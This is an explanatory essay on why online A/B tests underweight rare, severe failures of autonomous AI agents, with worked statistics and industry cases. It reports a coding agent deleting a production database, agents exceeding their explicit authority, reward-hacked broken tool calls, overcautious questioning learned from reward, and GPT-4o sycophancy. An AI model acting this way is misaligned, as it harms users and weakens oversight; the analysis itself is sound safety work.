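# Why online controlled experiments underweight rare, severe failures of autonomous actions

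## How an A/B test decides whether a feature ships

In an A/B test, or online controlled experiment, a company randomly assigns users to the current version of a product or a changed one and compares how the two groups fare. Software companies rely on these tests to decide whether to ship a new page design, ranking algorithm or price, meaning release it to everyone. They now also test AI agents this way, which are AI systems that can act on a user's behalf, for instance by editing files or sending messages. The change being tested may let an agent do more without asking a person first. This saves time in nearly every session, but the worst mistakes may occur only once in a hundred thousand sessions, so an experiment of ordinary size can contain a handful of them or none.

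Platforms with over ten million monthly users run 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Public figures collected in the paper show that Booking.com runs more than 25,000 a year, Microsoft about 100,000 and Meta hundreds of thousands.

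Most of these tests are short. The workshop's range was three days to three months, depending on how people use the product. A social network may need less than a week, while a travel site has to wait for people to book trips. Sigerson and colleagues, citing earlier work, say most experiments last two weeks or less. That figure goes back to *Top Challenges from the first Practical Online Controlled Experiments Summit* (2019), a paper from a summit of thirteen organizations, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Netflix. But at least seven platforms run some single-feature experiments for three months or more, and Facebook ran one on notifications for over a year.

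### Random assignment and the difference in averages

The company first chooses what share of users will see the change. Software then assigns each user to a group, or arm, usually by running an account number through a function whose output is effectively random. Each user stays in the same arm and so sees the same version on every visit. The control arm gets the current version, and the treatment arm gets the changed one. Because users are assigned by chance, the arms should be alike on average in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. Any difference between their results therefore comes from either the change or chance.

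The treatment effect is the difference in an outcome that the change causes, and companies usually report it as a difference between averages:

estimated effect = (average in treatment arm) − (average in control arm)

The standard error measures how far the luck of the draw typically moves this estimate. With s² for the variance of the outcome within an arm and n for the number of users in it,

standard error = √( s²(treatment)/n(treatment) + s²(control)/n(control) )

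Because n sits under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many users.

*A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) analyzes a real test that is small enough to work by hand. A website compared two landing pages over 35 days. Of the 82 visitors to the old page, 3 converted, meaning they took the action the site wanted, as did 12 of the 75 visitors to the new page. The conversion rates were 3.7% and 16.0%, so the estimated effect is 12.3 percentage points. A yes-or-no outcome with rate p has variance p(1 − p), so the standard error of the estimated effect is about 4.7 points.

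A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, in this case from about 3 to about 22 points. If a company ran many tests and computed such an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the change had no effect. The landing-page estimate is 2.6 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of 0.009. This is well below 0.05, the conventional threshold for calling a result statistically significant, and the website that publicized the result announced a 337% improvement.

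Kohavi and colleagues do not believe it. People often read a p-value of 0.05 as a 5% chance that the finding is false, an error that turns up even in testing vendors' documentation and in books on the subject. The chance that a significant finding is false also depends on how often ideas of that sort work at all, and on the test's power. Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. The usual target is 80%, at which a test misses one in five real effects of that size. If π is the share of ideas that have no effect, and only significant improvements count as wins, then at the 0.05 threshold

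chance that a win is false = 0.025π / ( 0.025π + power × (1 − π) )

The highest success rate in the published figures that Kohavi and colleagues use is one third of ideas. At that rate, about 6% of wins would be false in tests with 80% power. Kohavi and colleagues put the landing-page test's power at about 3%, and at that power 63% of wins would be false.

A test with little power to detect a harm will usually show no significant harm, whether or not the harm exists. Detecting a rarer harm requires more users.

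### From a result to a launch

A test tracks many metrics, and a company has to choose beforehand which of them decide whether the feature ships. Many companies use an overall evaluation criterion, a single metric for judging whether the change succeeded. A company may want users to still be using the product in six months, but a two-week test cannot measure that, so the criterion often relies on surrogates, short-term measures that stand in for the long-term outcome. Companies also track guardrail metrics, such as loading time or crash rate, which the change need not improve but must not worsen.

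*Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) states the resulting rule formally: ship if and only if at least one success metric is significant and all guardrail metrics confirm non-inferiority. To confirm non-inferiority, the test must show that any true worsening is smaller than a margin, the largest worsening the decision-maker will tolerate. With a 1% margin on loading time, for example, the whole confidence interval must lie below a 1% slowdown. If a team has set no margin, the rule requires only "non-deterioration", a weaker requirement. The main statistical risk the paper identifies for guardrails is a false alarm, in which a metric that is fine appears to have degraded and a good change fails to ship.

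Companies apply such rules with some discretion. *AgentX* (2026) describes an automated system for improving commercial recommendation software, in which a change that breaches a guardrail goes to human reviewers instead of being rejected automatically. A change with a large benefit and a moderate breach can still go ahead. The workshop participants in Sigerson and colleagues agreed that experimental estimates are one of several inputs, alongside judgments of drawbacks and benefits that the metrics leave out. A manager can therefore hold back a launch over a danger that the metrics miss, or approve one that a guardrail flagged.

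### Agents on live traffic

Teams that build AI features have two main ways to check a change before committing to it. An offline evaluation runs the new version on a fixed set of sample prompts, often with another language model grading the answers, and takes hours. An A/B test puts the new version in front of real users and often takes days or weeks. In *When Can You Ship on Offline Evals Alone?*, a post on Spotify's engineering blog, Schultzberg (2026) concludes that skipping the A/B test works only under strong assumptions that are hard to verify and can stop holding over time.

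Vendors now sell A/B testing for agents as a ready-made service. AWS's *A/B testing* documents how this works on Amazon's agent platform. A gateway splits live traffic by session between two versions of an agent, and automated evaluators score each session when it ends. The service then reports mean scores, a p-value and a confidence interval, and flags a difference as significant when the p-value is below 0.05. One command promotes the new version, and a second rolls it out.

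InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026) reported in November that Datadog, which sells monitoring software, had added tests of agent versions on production traffic to its product. *From traces to experiments*, by Virani, Goetz-Weiss and Silva, sets out the procedure the company recommends. A team specifies the change, the primary metric, the guardrails and a stopping rule in advance, runs the test until it meets the stopping rule, and ships the new version if it wins on the primary metric and stays within its guardrails. In the paper's example, an agent summarizes long customer-support threads. A new prompt has to raise the completeness of the summaries from 68% to at least 83%, while a score for tone stays at 90% or more and response times at the slow end grow by no more than 10%.

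Cursor tests its coding agent by running two or more versions side by side on real usage, according to Heule and Katz's *Continually improving our agent harness*. (The harness is the software that gives the model instructions and tools.) The company compares the versions' speed, token use and number of tool calls. To measure quality, it tracks what fraction of the agent's code is still in the user's codebase after fixed intervals, and has a language model read users' replies for signs of satisfaction. In one test, a more expensive model for summarizing context made a negligible difference to quality, so Cursor dropped it.

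### Autonomous actions and severe failures

An autonomous action is a step that an AI system takes without a person approving it, such as deleting a file or sending a message. A severe failure is an autonomous action that causes large damage that is hard or impossible to undo.

An incident in April 2026 came close to a textbook case. It happened at PocketOS, a small company that makes software car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and customer records. Its founder, Jeremy Crane, was using a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task in a staging environment, a test version of the software where mistakes should not reach customers. In a public X post, quoted at length for ABC News by Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, Crane wrote that the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume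 at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The volume held the live production database. The deletion took about nine seconds, required no confirmation, and also removed the volume's backups from view. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to April 24 and adds that some rental businesses could not find records for people arriving to collect their cars.

*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab) gives Railway's account of the incident. The agent found an access token on the user's machine that happened to carry the broadest permissions Railway offers. Railway's API accepted the agent's request to delete a volume, as it would have from any script. Railway's dashboard would have allowed 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the API deleted the volume immediately, with no undo. Railway has since added the same 48-hour delay to the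 API.

Railway also recovered the data. Its chief executive told Leib that this took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in touch, though Crane counted 30 hours of disruption. The case is near the edge of the definition because the damage was large and PocketOS could not reverse it, but its supplier could. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes what looks like a worse outcome, the loss of months of work on a finished season. The published accounts of the PocketOS deletion do not connect it with an A/B test, and much of the detail comes from two companies with a stake in who is blamed, but it is still a fair example of the kind of event at issue. If Cursor had been comparing two versions of its agent that day, the session that deleted the database would have been one among a great many in which the agent wrote some code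 and the user moved on.

### A running example: ask-first and act-first

In a hypothetical example, a company has an assistant, ask-first, that requests approval before consequential steps. Ask-first still occasionally causes a severe failure, because it sometimes does not recognize a step as consequential and takes it without asking. The company has built a second version, act-first, that proceeds without requesting approval, and wants to know whether to ship it.

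Act-first saves users time worth an average of $0.10 a session. It also raises the rate of severe failures from 10 to 20 per million sessions, and each one costs whoever bears it an average of $20,000.

| | Ask-first | Act-first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of time saved per session, compared with ask-first | $0.00 | $0.10 | +$0.10 |
| Severe failures per million sessions | 10 | 20 | +10 |
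| Expected cost of severe failures per session | $0.20 | $0.40 | +$0.20 |
| Expected severe failures in 200,000 sessions | 2 | 4 | +2 |

The true net effect of act-first is therefore $0.10 − $0.20, a loss of $0.10 a session. With ten extra failures per million sessions, act-first breaks even if each failure costs $0.10 ÷ 0.00001, or $10,000, and does net harm if each costs more. At $5,000 a failure, it would be the better product by $0.05 a session.

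The company runs a test with 200,000 sessions in each arm, and for simplicity each session comes from a different user. Suppose the value of time saved per session has a standard deviation of $5 in both arms. The standard error of the difference is then 5 × √(2/200,000), or about $0.016. If the estimate equals the true value of $0.10, the 95% confidence interval runs from about $0.07 to $0.13. The estimate is more than six standard errors above zero, so time saved passes as a success metric. If the guardrails are response time and crash rate, and both stay within their limits, the rule is to ship the feature. Every million sessions after launch then save users $100,000 worth of time and cause $200,000 in additional damage.

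## Why the measured effects of autonomy are mostly benefits

The act-first test illustrates a more general argument that testing favors autonomy, which has four steps:

1. The gains from acting without asking are frequent and immediate, and the user feels them.
2. The worst losses are rare, arrive late or fall on other people.
3. Companies ship the versions that do best on the metrics they track.
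4. A company that keeps testing therefore ends up with more autonomy than pays.

The fourth step can happen without anyone making a reckless decision. Suppose the company moves from ask-first to act-first in three stages, dropping one kind of approval request at a time, and tests each stage on 400,000 sessions per arm. Together, the stages save the same $0.10 per session and add the same ten severe failures per million sessions, with each failure costing $20,000.

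| Approval the assistant stops requesting | Time saved per session | Extra severe failures per million sessions | Cost of those failures per session | Net effect per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing files | $0.045 | 0.5 | $0.01 | +$0.035 |
| Running commands | $0.030 | 1 | $0.02 | +$0.010 |
| Deleting data | $0.025 | 8.5 | $0.17 | −$0.145 |

In a test of this size, any estimate above about $0.022 is statistically significant. If each estimate equals its true value, the company ships all three stages. The product is $0.045 a session better than ask-first after the second stage but $0.10 worse after the third, so the company should have stopped after the second. In the third test, the company could expect about five severe failures in the control arm and eight in the treatment arm, a gap that chance often produces.

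### What users gain when the assistant stops asking

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), so most prompts take up time and change nothing. People also turn the prompts off as they get used to the tool. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions gave the agent full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Part of that rise may come from people changing a default setting that never suited them.

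Output also seems to go up. LeadDev reported on a University of Chicago study in which companies that made Cursor's agent their default merged 39% more pull requests (proposed code changes) than companies that did not. Their rates of reverting and fixing code got no worse. But making an agent the default is a bigger change than removing its approval prompts, so the 39% increase is weak evidence about the effect of removing prompts.

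Users also appear to like some questions. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions to make with an AI assistant, such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. These participants felt better understood, were more satisfied and spent less time checking the answers. They also accepted more answers unchanged, including answers with an error that the researchers had planted. In an A/B test that tracked satisfaction, the version that asked questions would probably have won, even though its users let more errors through.

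The quality of an agent's questions matters a great deal. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) cites two earlier studies of search systems, in which users were most satisfied after answering a useful question but rated sessions with a poor question below sessions with none. Current agents ask many poor questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested computer-using agents with simulated users and found that only 24% of the agents' 609 questions were about a requirement the user had left out, while more than half were about something the user had already said. Across runs of the same task, four models succeeded more often when they asked a question, and five succeeded less often.

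The first premise therefore holds for routine approval requests, the kind ask-first makes, but much less well for questions about what the user wants. The gains from autonomy may also take time to appear. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that users may have to discover what a new model can do before an experiment can show that it is better. If users hand over more work only after hundreds of sessions, a two-week test will understate the benefits of autonomy as well as its harms.

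### Common mistakes and severe ones

Coding agents often make mistakes, and users complain about them. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent or pushed back on its work for about half of their prompts, while the agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. An A/B test can easily detect mistakes this common. If the act-first agent wrote noticeably worse code, users would complain more and keep less of the code, and the company would see both within days.

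Damage that is hard to undo is much rarer. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search 20,574 sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to what the agent had done, and found 16,118. In 90.5% of them, the only harm was extra effort for the developer or lost trust, and in 8.44% the agent did damage that was easy to reverse. In 11 episodes, or 0.07%, the damage was hard to reverse. In most of these, the agent exceeded its explicit authority, for example by finalizing a release without confirmation, or by rewriting a project's history and deleting uncommitted work. In nine of the 11, the damage affected the wider project or systems outside it, whereas the easily reversed damage was mostly broken code.

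Eleven episodes in 20,574 sessions is about one in 1,900, far more than the 20 per million in the running example. But the study's category is broader than the example's and includes an agent downgrading core software packages, which need not cost anyone $20,000. The count is also uncertain, because the model's severity grades matched the experts' on only 64% of a test sample. The study supports the claim that the worst losses are rare. It cannot show whether those losses appear late or affect people other than the developer, because it counted an episode only if the developer objected during the session.

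Fewer approval prompts do not necessarily lead to more harm. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious unintended harm less often where an automated check had replaced the prompts.

Some harm is fairly common but invisible to the user. Baumann and colleagues ran a security scanner on the code that developers committed. Commits written almost entirely by the agent introduced 0.47 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 for commits that human and agent wrote together. Yet developers kept 65% of the agent's code in the first group and 56% in the second. The less secure way of working would therefore score higher on a metric of how much agent code survives. More code can survive because it was better or because nobody looked at it closely.

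### Training on live responses at Cursor

In April 2025, OpenAI shipped an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that users in the A/B test seemed to like the update, while some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation for sycophancy, and it followed the test results over the testers' doubts. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout. Sycophancy shows up in ordinary conversations, which helps explain why OpenAI caught it over a weekend. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 sessions could take much longer to notice.

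Cursor, which became Grok Build at the end of November (Bonifacic, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026), goes further and trains its coding model, Composer, on users' responses. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026), a post on the company's site, describes the process. In reinforcement learning (RL), each thing the model does earns a number, the reward, and training makes high-reward behavior more likely. Cursor puts a version of Composer in front of users, collects billions of tokens from their sessions, converts their responses into rewards and updates the model. It then runs offline evaluations to check that nothing has become significantly worse, and deploys the result. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several new versions a day.

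In A/B testing of Composer 1.5, agent edits that persist in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delay fell by 10.3%. The post gives no sample sizes or confidence intervals, so the reliability of these figures is hard to judge. All three metrics cover ordinary use, and none specifically measures destructive actions. Users typically respond to a suggested edit within an hour, which is soon enough for a five-hour update cycle, but damage that surfaces the following week comes too late to inform that update.

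The post also describes two ways in which the training went wrong. The first involved tool calls, the requests a model makes to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Suppose that success on a task earns +1 and failure −1. If the model has a chance q of succeeding, a real attempt earns on average

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

which is negative whenever q is below one half. A broken tool call earned nothing, because Cursor threw the example away, and nothing is better than a negative number. Training duly taught the model to emit broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also earns −1, a real attempt is better whenever there is any chance of success. An A/B test has a similar weakness if its analysis drops sessions that end without a valid score.

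### Questions in place of risky edits

In the second failure, training pushed the model toward caution. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it could not lose reward for code it did not write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Jackson and colleagues want the model to ask when a prompt is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed. Without intervention, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward to stop it.

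An earlier Cursor product shows the same arithmetic with numbers. Tab suggests a programmer's next edit, and Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate its training with a simplified reward of 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

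so the model should make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The model that Cursor trained with a more complicated version of this reward makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate is 28% higher. Multiplying the two (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) gives about as many accepted suggestions as before, so nearly all of the reduction came from suggestions that users would have rejected.

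In both cases live signals made the product do less. Cursor treated this as an improvement in Tab and as a defect in Composer. GitHub also treated caution as a defect in an early edit-suggestion model trained on pull requests, which often did nothing and performed worse than an ordinary language model. These judgments are reasonable, since a coding agent that asks more and more questions and writes less and less code is not much use. People at Cursor, rather than the signals, determined how much the agent should ask, after watching a graph of how often it edited code. The post does not report how many of the avoided edits would have caused trouble, or how serious it would have been.

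"Risky" here also means only that an edit was likely to lower the reward, mostly through a common mistake that the user notices. Severe failures need a far stricter threshold than Tab's 25%. If acting without asking gains $0.10 when it goes well and loses $20,000 when it goes badly, it is worthwhile only when the chance of going badly is below about 5 in a million. A reward built from persisting edits and dissatisfied replies cannot train a model to distinguish 5 in a million from 50 in a million, because the difference hardly ever appears in the data.

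### When repeated testing goes too far

Whether the fourth step follows depends on how much of the harm reaches the metrics. Let m be the share of the added severe-failure cost that the test registers, and c the cost per session of any extra ordinary mistakes, which users see and the test measures in full. The measured effect of act-first is then

$0.10 − c − $0.20m

If act-first makes no extra ordinary mistakes, it looks beneficial as long as the test misses more than half of the added severe harm. If extra ordinary mistakes cost $0.04 a session, the test has to miss more than 70% of that harm for act-first to look beneficial. If they cost more than $0.10, act-first fails the test even when no severe harm is detected. Visible mistakes can therefore keep autonomy from looking beneficial, and they may often have done so with the agents of early 2026, which drew objections on nearly half of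 prompts.

This check weakens as models improve. Tang and colleagues found that the rate of episodes per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, while violations of developers' explicit constraints made up a growing share of the remaining episodes. These violations and faulty code occurred in the same session less often than chance would predict, which suggests they are separate problems. So an agent can get better at writing code, and win more tests, without getting much better at staying within its authority.

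An assistant that reliably recognized irreversible actions could ask only about those and keep most of the time saved. Anthropic used its own model to classify nearly a million tool calls and estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible. In the three-stage example, the version that still asks before deleting data roughly follows this approach. It is the best of the four versions for users, but it loses the last test by $0.025 a session.

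## Rare large losses and the sample average

An average over all the sessions act-first will ever run includes every catastrophe at full cost. If the company knew that average, it would see the loss of $0.10 a session and keep ask-first. But it only has the average from its test, which usually has too few sessions to include a loss that occurs once in several million. Even with unlimited data, the average can be the same whether everyone loses a little or a few people are ruined.

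### Rare, severe, irreversible and correlated losses

A loss is rare if it has a low probability and severe if it is large, and it can be either without being the other. Withdrawing the feature prevents further losses but does not repair irreversible ones that have already happened.

Correlated losses share a cause, so they occur together. Suppose act-first's failures come in batches of 100 because a faulty update makes the agent fail in many accounts at once. An arm of 200,000 sessions still has four expected failures, but only 0.04 expected batches, so about 96% of tests will contain none. At $20,000 a failure, each batch is in effect a single loss of $2 million. Adding users may not help, because if the cause arises once every two years, a two-week test will miss it about 98% of the time.

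### The running example with unequal losses

The running example priced every severe failure at $20,000. Suppose instead that 99 in 100 severe failures cost $1,000 and one in 100 costs $1,901,000. The average is the same:

0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,901,000 = $20,000

Act-first therefore still loses $0.10 a session. It causes a giant loss once in five million sessions, compared with once in ten million for ask-first. If such events are independent, the chance of seeing none is e^(−λ), where λ is the expected number. The act-first arm averages four severe failures but only 0.04 giant losses per test, so about 96% of tests contain no giant loss in that arm.

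Suppose the company records every loss at full cost and subtracts it from the value of time saved, which is more than most companies would manage. These are the results it could get:

| Where giant losses occur | Share of tests | Typical estimate of act-first's net effect per session |
|---|---|---|
| Neither arm | 94.2% | +$0.09 |
| Act-first arm only | 3.8% | −$9.4 |
| Ask-first arm only | 1.9% | +$9.6 |
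| Both arms | 0.1% | +$0.09 |

Over many repetitions these estimates average −$0.10, the true effect, so the method is unbiased, but hardly any single test produces an estimate near that value. In the most common case, the usual formula gives a standard error of about $0.02 and a 95% confidence interval from $0.05 to $0.13, so act-first looks clearly profitable. The true standard error is about $2.33. The formula's figure is far too small because it uses the variance in the sample, and the sample contains none of the losses that create most of the variance. Only about 6% of the 95% intervals calculated this way contain the true effect.

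A test does not give a significant result even when a very large loss occurs in the act-first arm. One loss of size L among n sessions raises the arm's average loss by L/n. It also adds about L²/n to the variance, which makes the standard error about √(L²/n²) = L/n. The estimate is therefore about one standard error from zero however large L is, and the p-value is about 0.32.

Microsoft's *p-Values for Your p-Values* describes the same pattern in real data. The company's experimentation team simulated 200 A/A tests, in which both groups get the same version, on a metric where a logging error had given one user over a million clicks. All 200 p-values were close to 0.32. Another metric counted an action that only 15 users had taken, and the team advised dropping such a metric or at least not treating it as reliable. This is sensible advice about p-values, but a company that applies it to severe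 failures will remove them from the results, and a manager would then have to learn of the $1.9 million loss from an incident report.

### Heavy tails

A distribution has a heavy tail if a few extreme outcomes make up much of the total. In the example, giant losses are 1% of severe failures but account for 95% of their cost. Ordinary business metrics can have heavy tails too. Tripuraneni, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2021), who studied tests at Amazon, call heavy-tailed data commonplace in large randomized trials.

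When losses are heavy-tailed, most of them are smaller than the mean, because a few huge ones pull the mean up. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) gives the example of a lognormal distribution (one where the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve) in which 85% of observations fall below the mean and half fall below 13% of it. Sample averages are lopsided in the same way, though less so. Most samples miss the largest losses, so their averages are too low, and the few samples that include one have averages that are far too high.

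The sample average can be far below the true mean even with centuries of records. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) fitted a curve to the tail of war casualties and calculated the mean implied by that curve. In one version of the data, this mean was 1.6 to 7.5 times the sample average, depending on the smallest conflict included. The estimate assumes the curve holds for wars larger than any on record.

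More data makes the sample average more accurate, but sometimes very slowly. Under a power law, the chance that a loss exceeds x is roughly proportional to x^(−α) for large x, so a smaller α means a heavier tail. If α is above 2, the variance is finite and quadrupling the sample eventually halves the typical error of the average. If α is between 1 and 2, the error shrinks only in proportion to n^(−(1 − 1/α)), where n is the sample size. The "80/20" rule, under which a fifth of cases account for four fifths of the total, corresponds to an α of about 1.14. Halving the error then takes about 280 times as much data.

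In *How Much Data Do You Need?*, Taleb (2018) calculated how many observations give an average as stable as that of 30 draws from a normal distribution. A power law with α = 3 needs 543, and one in which 20% of cases account for 80% of the total needs more than a billion times as many as the normal. If α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite and the sample average grows without limit as data accumulates (*Infinite-mean models in risk management*, 2024). Real losses have a finite mean and variance because an agent cannot destroy more than exists. With enough data, the sample average will therefore approach the true mean, but the required sample may be far larger than a company can collect.

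### When the central limit theorem is a poor guide

A 95% confidence interval uses 1.96 because, by the central limit theorem, the average of many independent observations with finite variance is approximately normal. The number of observations needed for this approximation depends heavily on skewness, a measure of how lopsided the distribution is. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters*, recommend at least 355 × s² users per arm, where s is the skewness. Revenue per user at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, had a skewness of 17.9, which requires about 114,000 users per arm.

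For an event with a small probability p, s² is about 1/p, so the rule requires enough sessions to expect about 355 events per arm. For act-first's giant losses, that means 1.8 billion sessions. The true requirement is lower because some of the skewness cancels when a company subtracts one arm's average from the other's. All of it would cancel if the arms had the same size and distribution, but act-first has twice as many giant losses. A formula in *Beyond Normality* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a requirement of roughly 100 million sessions per arm for similar accuracy, or 500 times the size of the test.

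Gong and colleagues also show that skewness changes how often a test errs in each direction. A million times, they drew a control group of 100 and a treatment group of 1,000 from the same data on how many videos people published on a large platform. Because there was no real difference between the groups, a correct test would have declared the treatment better 2.5% of the time and worse 2.5% of the time. Instead, the test declared it better more often than that and worse less often. The total error rate can look normal in such cases because the two deviations largely cancel.

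In that experiment, the long tail consisted of high values and the treatment group was larger than the control group. By the same formula, when the long tail consists of losses, a smaller treatment group makes false approvals more common. Companies often test risky changes on a small share of users to limit the damage. This is a good precaution, but if the losses are heavy-tailed, it also biases the significance test toward approving the change.

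### Many small tests or a few large ones

In *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (2020), Azevedo, Deng and colleagues use heavy tails to argue for smaller tests. In their model, a firm has many ideas and a limited number of users to test them on. Each idea has an unknown average effect, and a test on n users measures that effect with normally distributed noise of variance σ²/n. The firm ships every idea whose expected value, given its test result, is positive.

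A 2018 draft of the paper explains the main result with a shortcut. Suppose the firm ships only ideas that score several standard errors above zero, and so reliably catches those whose true effect is above about 7σ/√n. If effects across ideas follow a power law with exponent α, then

value of the ideas caught ∝ n^((α−1)/2)

value of one more user ∝ n^((α−3)/2)

When α is below 3, a few ideas are so good that even a noisy test can detect them. Adding users therefore helps most while a test is still small, and the firm should spread its users over many ideas. When α is above 3, the first few users in a test are almost worthless because they cannot change the decision, so a firm with few users should run a few large tests.

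The draft applies this to 1,466 Bing experiments that averaged about 19 million users each. For the share of searches in which users found what they wanted, it estimates α at 1.15. A test with 1 million users would have captured about 75% of the value of one with 20 million, and running 20% more tests on the same total number of users would have raised gains by about 18%. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues, 2024) gives similar advice for Netflix even with thin-tailed effects, provided that tests cost nothing to run.

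In both papers, the relevant distribution is across ideas. An outstanding idea helps many users, so its benefit appears in almost any sample of them. Act-first instead has a heavy tail across sessions within a single idea. If the company cut each arm from 200,000 sessions to 25,000, the time saved would still be significant, at 2.2 standard errors above zero, but the chance of a giant loss appearing in the act-first arm would fall from about 4% to 0.5%.

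Small tests can catch some harmful ideas. The draft lists avoiding a negative outlier among their uses, and a version of the agent that broke code in every tenth session would quickly fail such a test. The draft defends assuming normal noise because Bing's experiment arms contain millions of users, and it suggests extending the model to cases where the central limit theorem is a bad approximation. Act-first is such a case. Sudijono and colleagues also advise against using their method on experiments unlike the past ones behind its estimates, which would probably exclude an experiment that removes an agent's approval step.

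### Heavy-tailed benefits

Autonomy may also have rare, very large benefits that a short test misses. An agent that acts without approval might stop a cyberattack at night while the person who would approve the step is asleep. Suppose act-first brings one extra rescue worth $1,901,000 in every ten million sessions. That adds $0.19 a session and turns the true loss of $0.10 into a gain of $0.09, the same gain most of the tests would have shown.

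This objection is strong where delay does serious harm, as in security or keeping a service running. It is weaker for a coding or office assistant, where skipping a prompt saves someone a few seconds or, at most, the hours until they return to their desk. The loss from an irreversible deletion has no such limit. The Bing data can't resolve this, because they describe the average effects of ideas rather than the outcomes of individual sessions. The pattern in those data also varies by metric. For search success, the largest measured gain was 1.5% and the largest loss was 0.2%, while for another short-run metric the largest gain was 6% and the largest loss was 13%.

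### Risk neutrality and risk aversion

A risk-neutral decision-maker judges options only by their expected value, while a risk-averse one gives up some expected value to avoid large losses. A firm with many independent losses, each small compared with its capital, can reasonably be risk-neutral. Over a billion sessions, act-first would cause about 200 giant losses costing $380 million in total, with a standard deviation of only $27 million. A company large enough to pay that could budget for it like any other expense. It would still reject act-first, because the expected value is negative once those losses are counted.

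The spread matters more for the customer. Suppose the time saved were worth $0.30 a session, making act-first better than ask-first by $0.10 on average. A small business running 1,000 sessions a year would save $300 and face about $200 in expected extra losses, nearly all of it from a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $1,901,000. If the business is worth $2 million and values each doubling of its wealth equally, a standard model of risk aversion, avoiding that chance is worth about $600 a year to it, so it should refuse act-first unless the vendor or an insurer covers the loss. Pooling these losses works for the vendor or insurer only while they are independent, since a single fault that caused all 200 giant losses in one week would cost $380 million.

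Counting losses more heavily than gains does not help if the large losses are missing from the data. Sudijono and colleagues calculate that, in one Netflix program, the usual 0.05 threshold would be optimal only for a firm that weighted losses about 60 times as heavily as gains. That weight applies to an idea's average effect, and in 94% of act-first tests the estimated average is far enough above zero that even such a cautious firm would ship the idea. Conditional value at risk, the average loss within a chosen worst fraction of outcomes, measures the tail directly, but estimating it still requires data from the tail.

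The employees who propose a launch may also face less risk than the firm. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models an engineer who receives a bonus for each launch plus a share of the feature's long-run value, with a cap on what the engineer can lose. The paper finds that a launch bonus can still be part of the best contract, but that the cap weakens the deterrent against harmful launches. For example, with a 1% share and a $50,000 cap, a feature that loses $500 million costs the engineer no more than one that loses $5 million.

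## Sample sizes needed to detect rare harm

The 200,000 sessions in each arm of the act-first test are plenty for measuring time saved but far too few for measuring severe failures. A standard calculation gives the number of sessions needed to count the failures, ignoring the size of each loss. Counting failures is easier than measuring total losses because one very large loss adds only one to the count.

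### The formula for comparing two rates

Let p₀ be the rate of severe failures per session under ask-first, p₁ the rate under act-first, and n the number of sessions in each arm. Each arm's variance, p(1 − p), is almost exactly p when p is tiny, so

standard error of the difference ≈ √( (p₀ + p₁)/n )

A difference is significant at the 0.05 level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates scatter around the true difference in roughly a bell curve, and 80% of a bell curve lies above a point 0.84 standard deviations below its center. For 80% power, the true difference therefore has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Setting p₁ − p₀ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

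n per arm ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₀ + p₁) / (p₁ − p₀)²

Detecting a doubling from 10 to 20 per million requires 7.84 × 0.00003 / 0.00001², or about 2.35 million sessions per arm, almost 12 times the size of the running test. A doubling from 1 to 2 per million requires 23.5 million.

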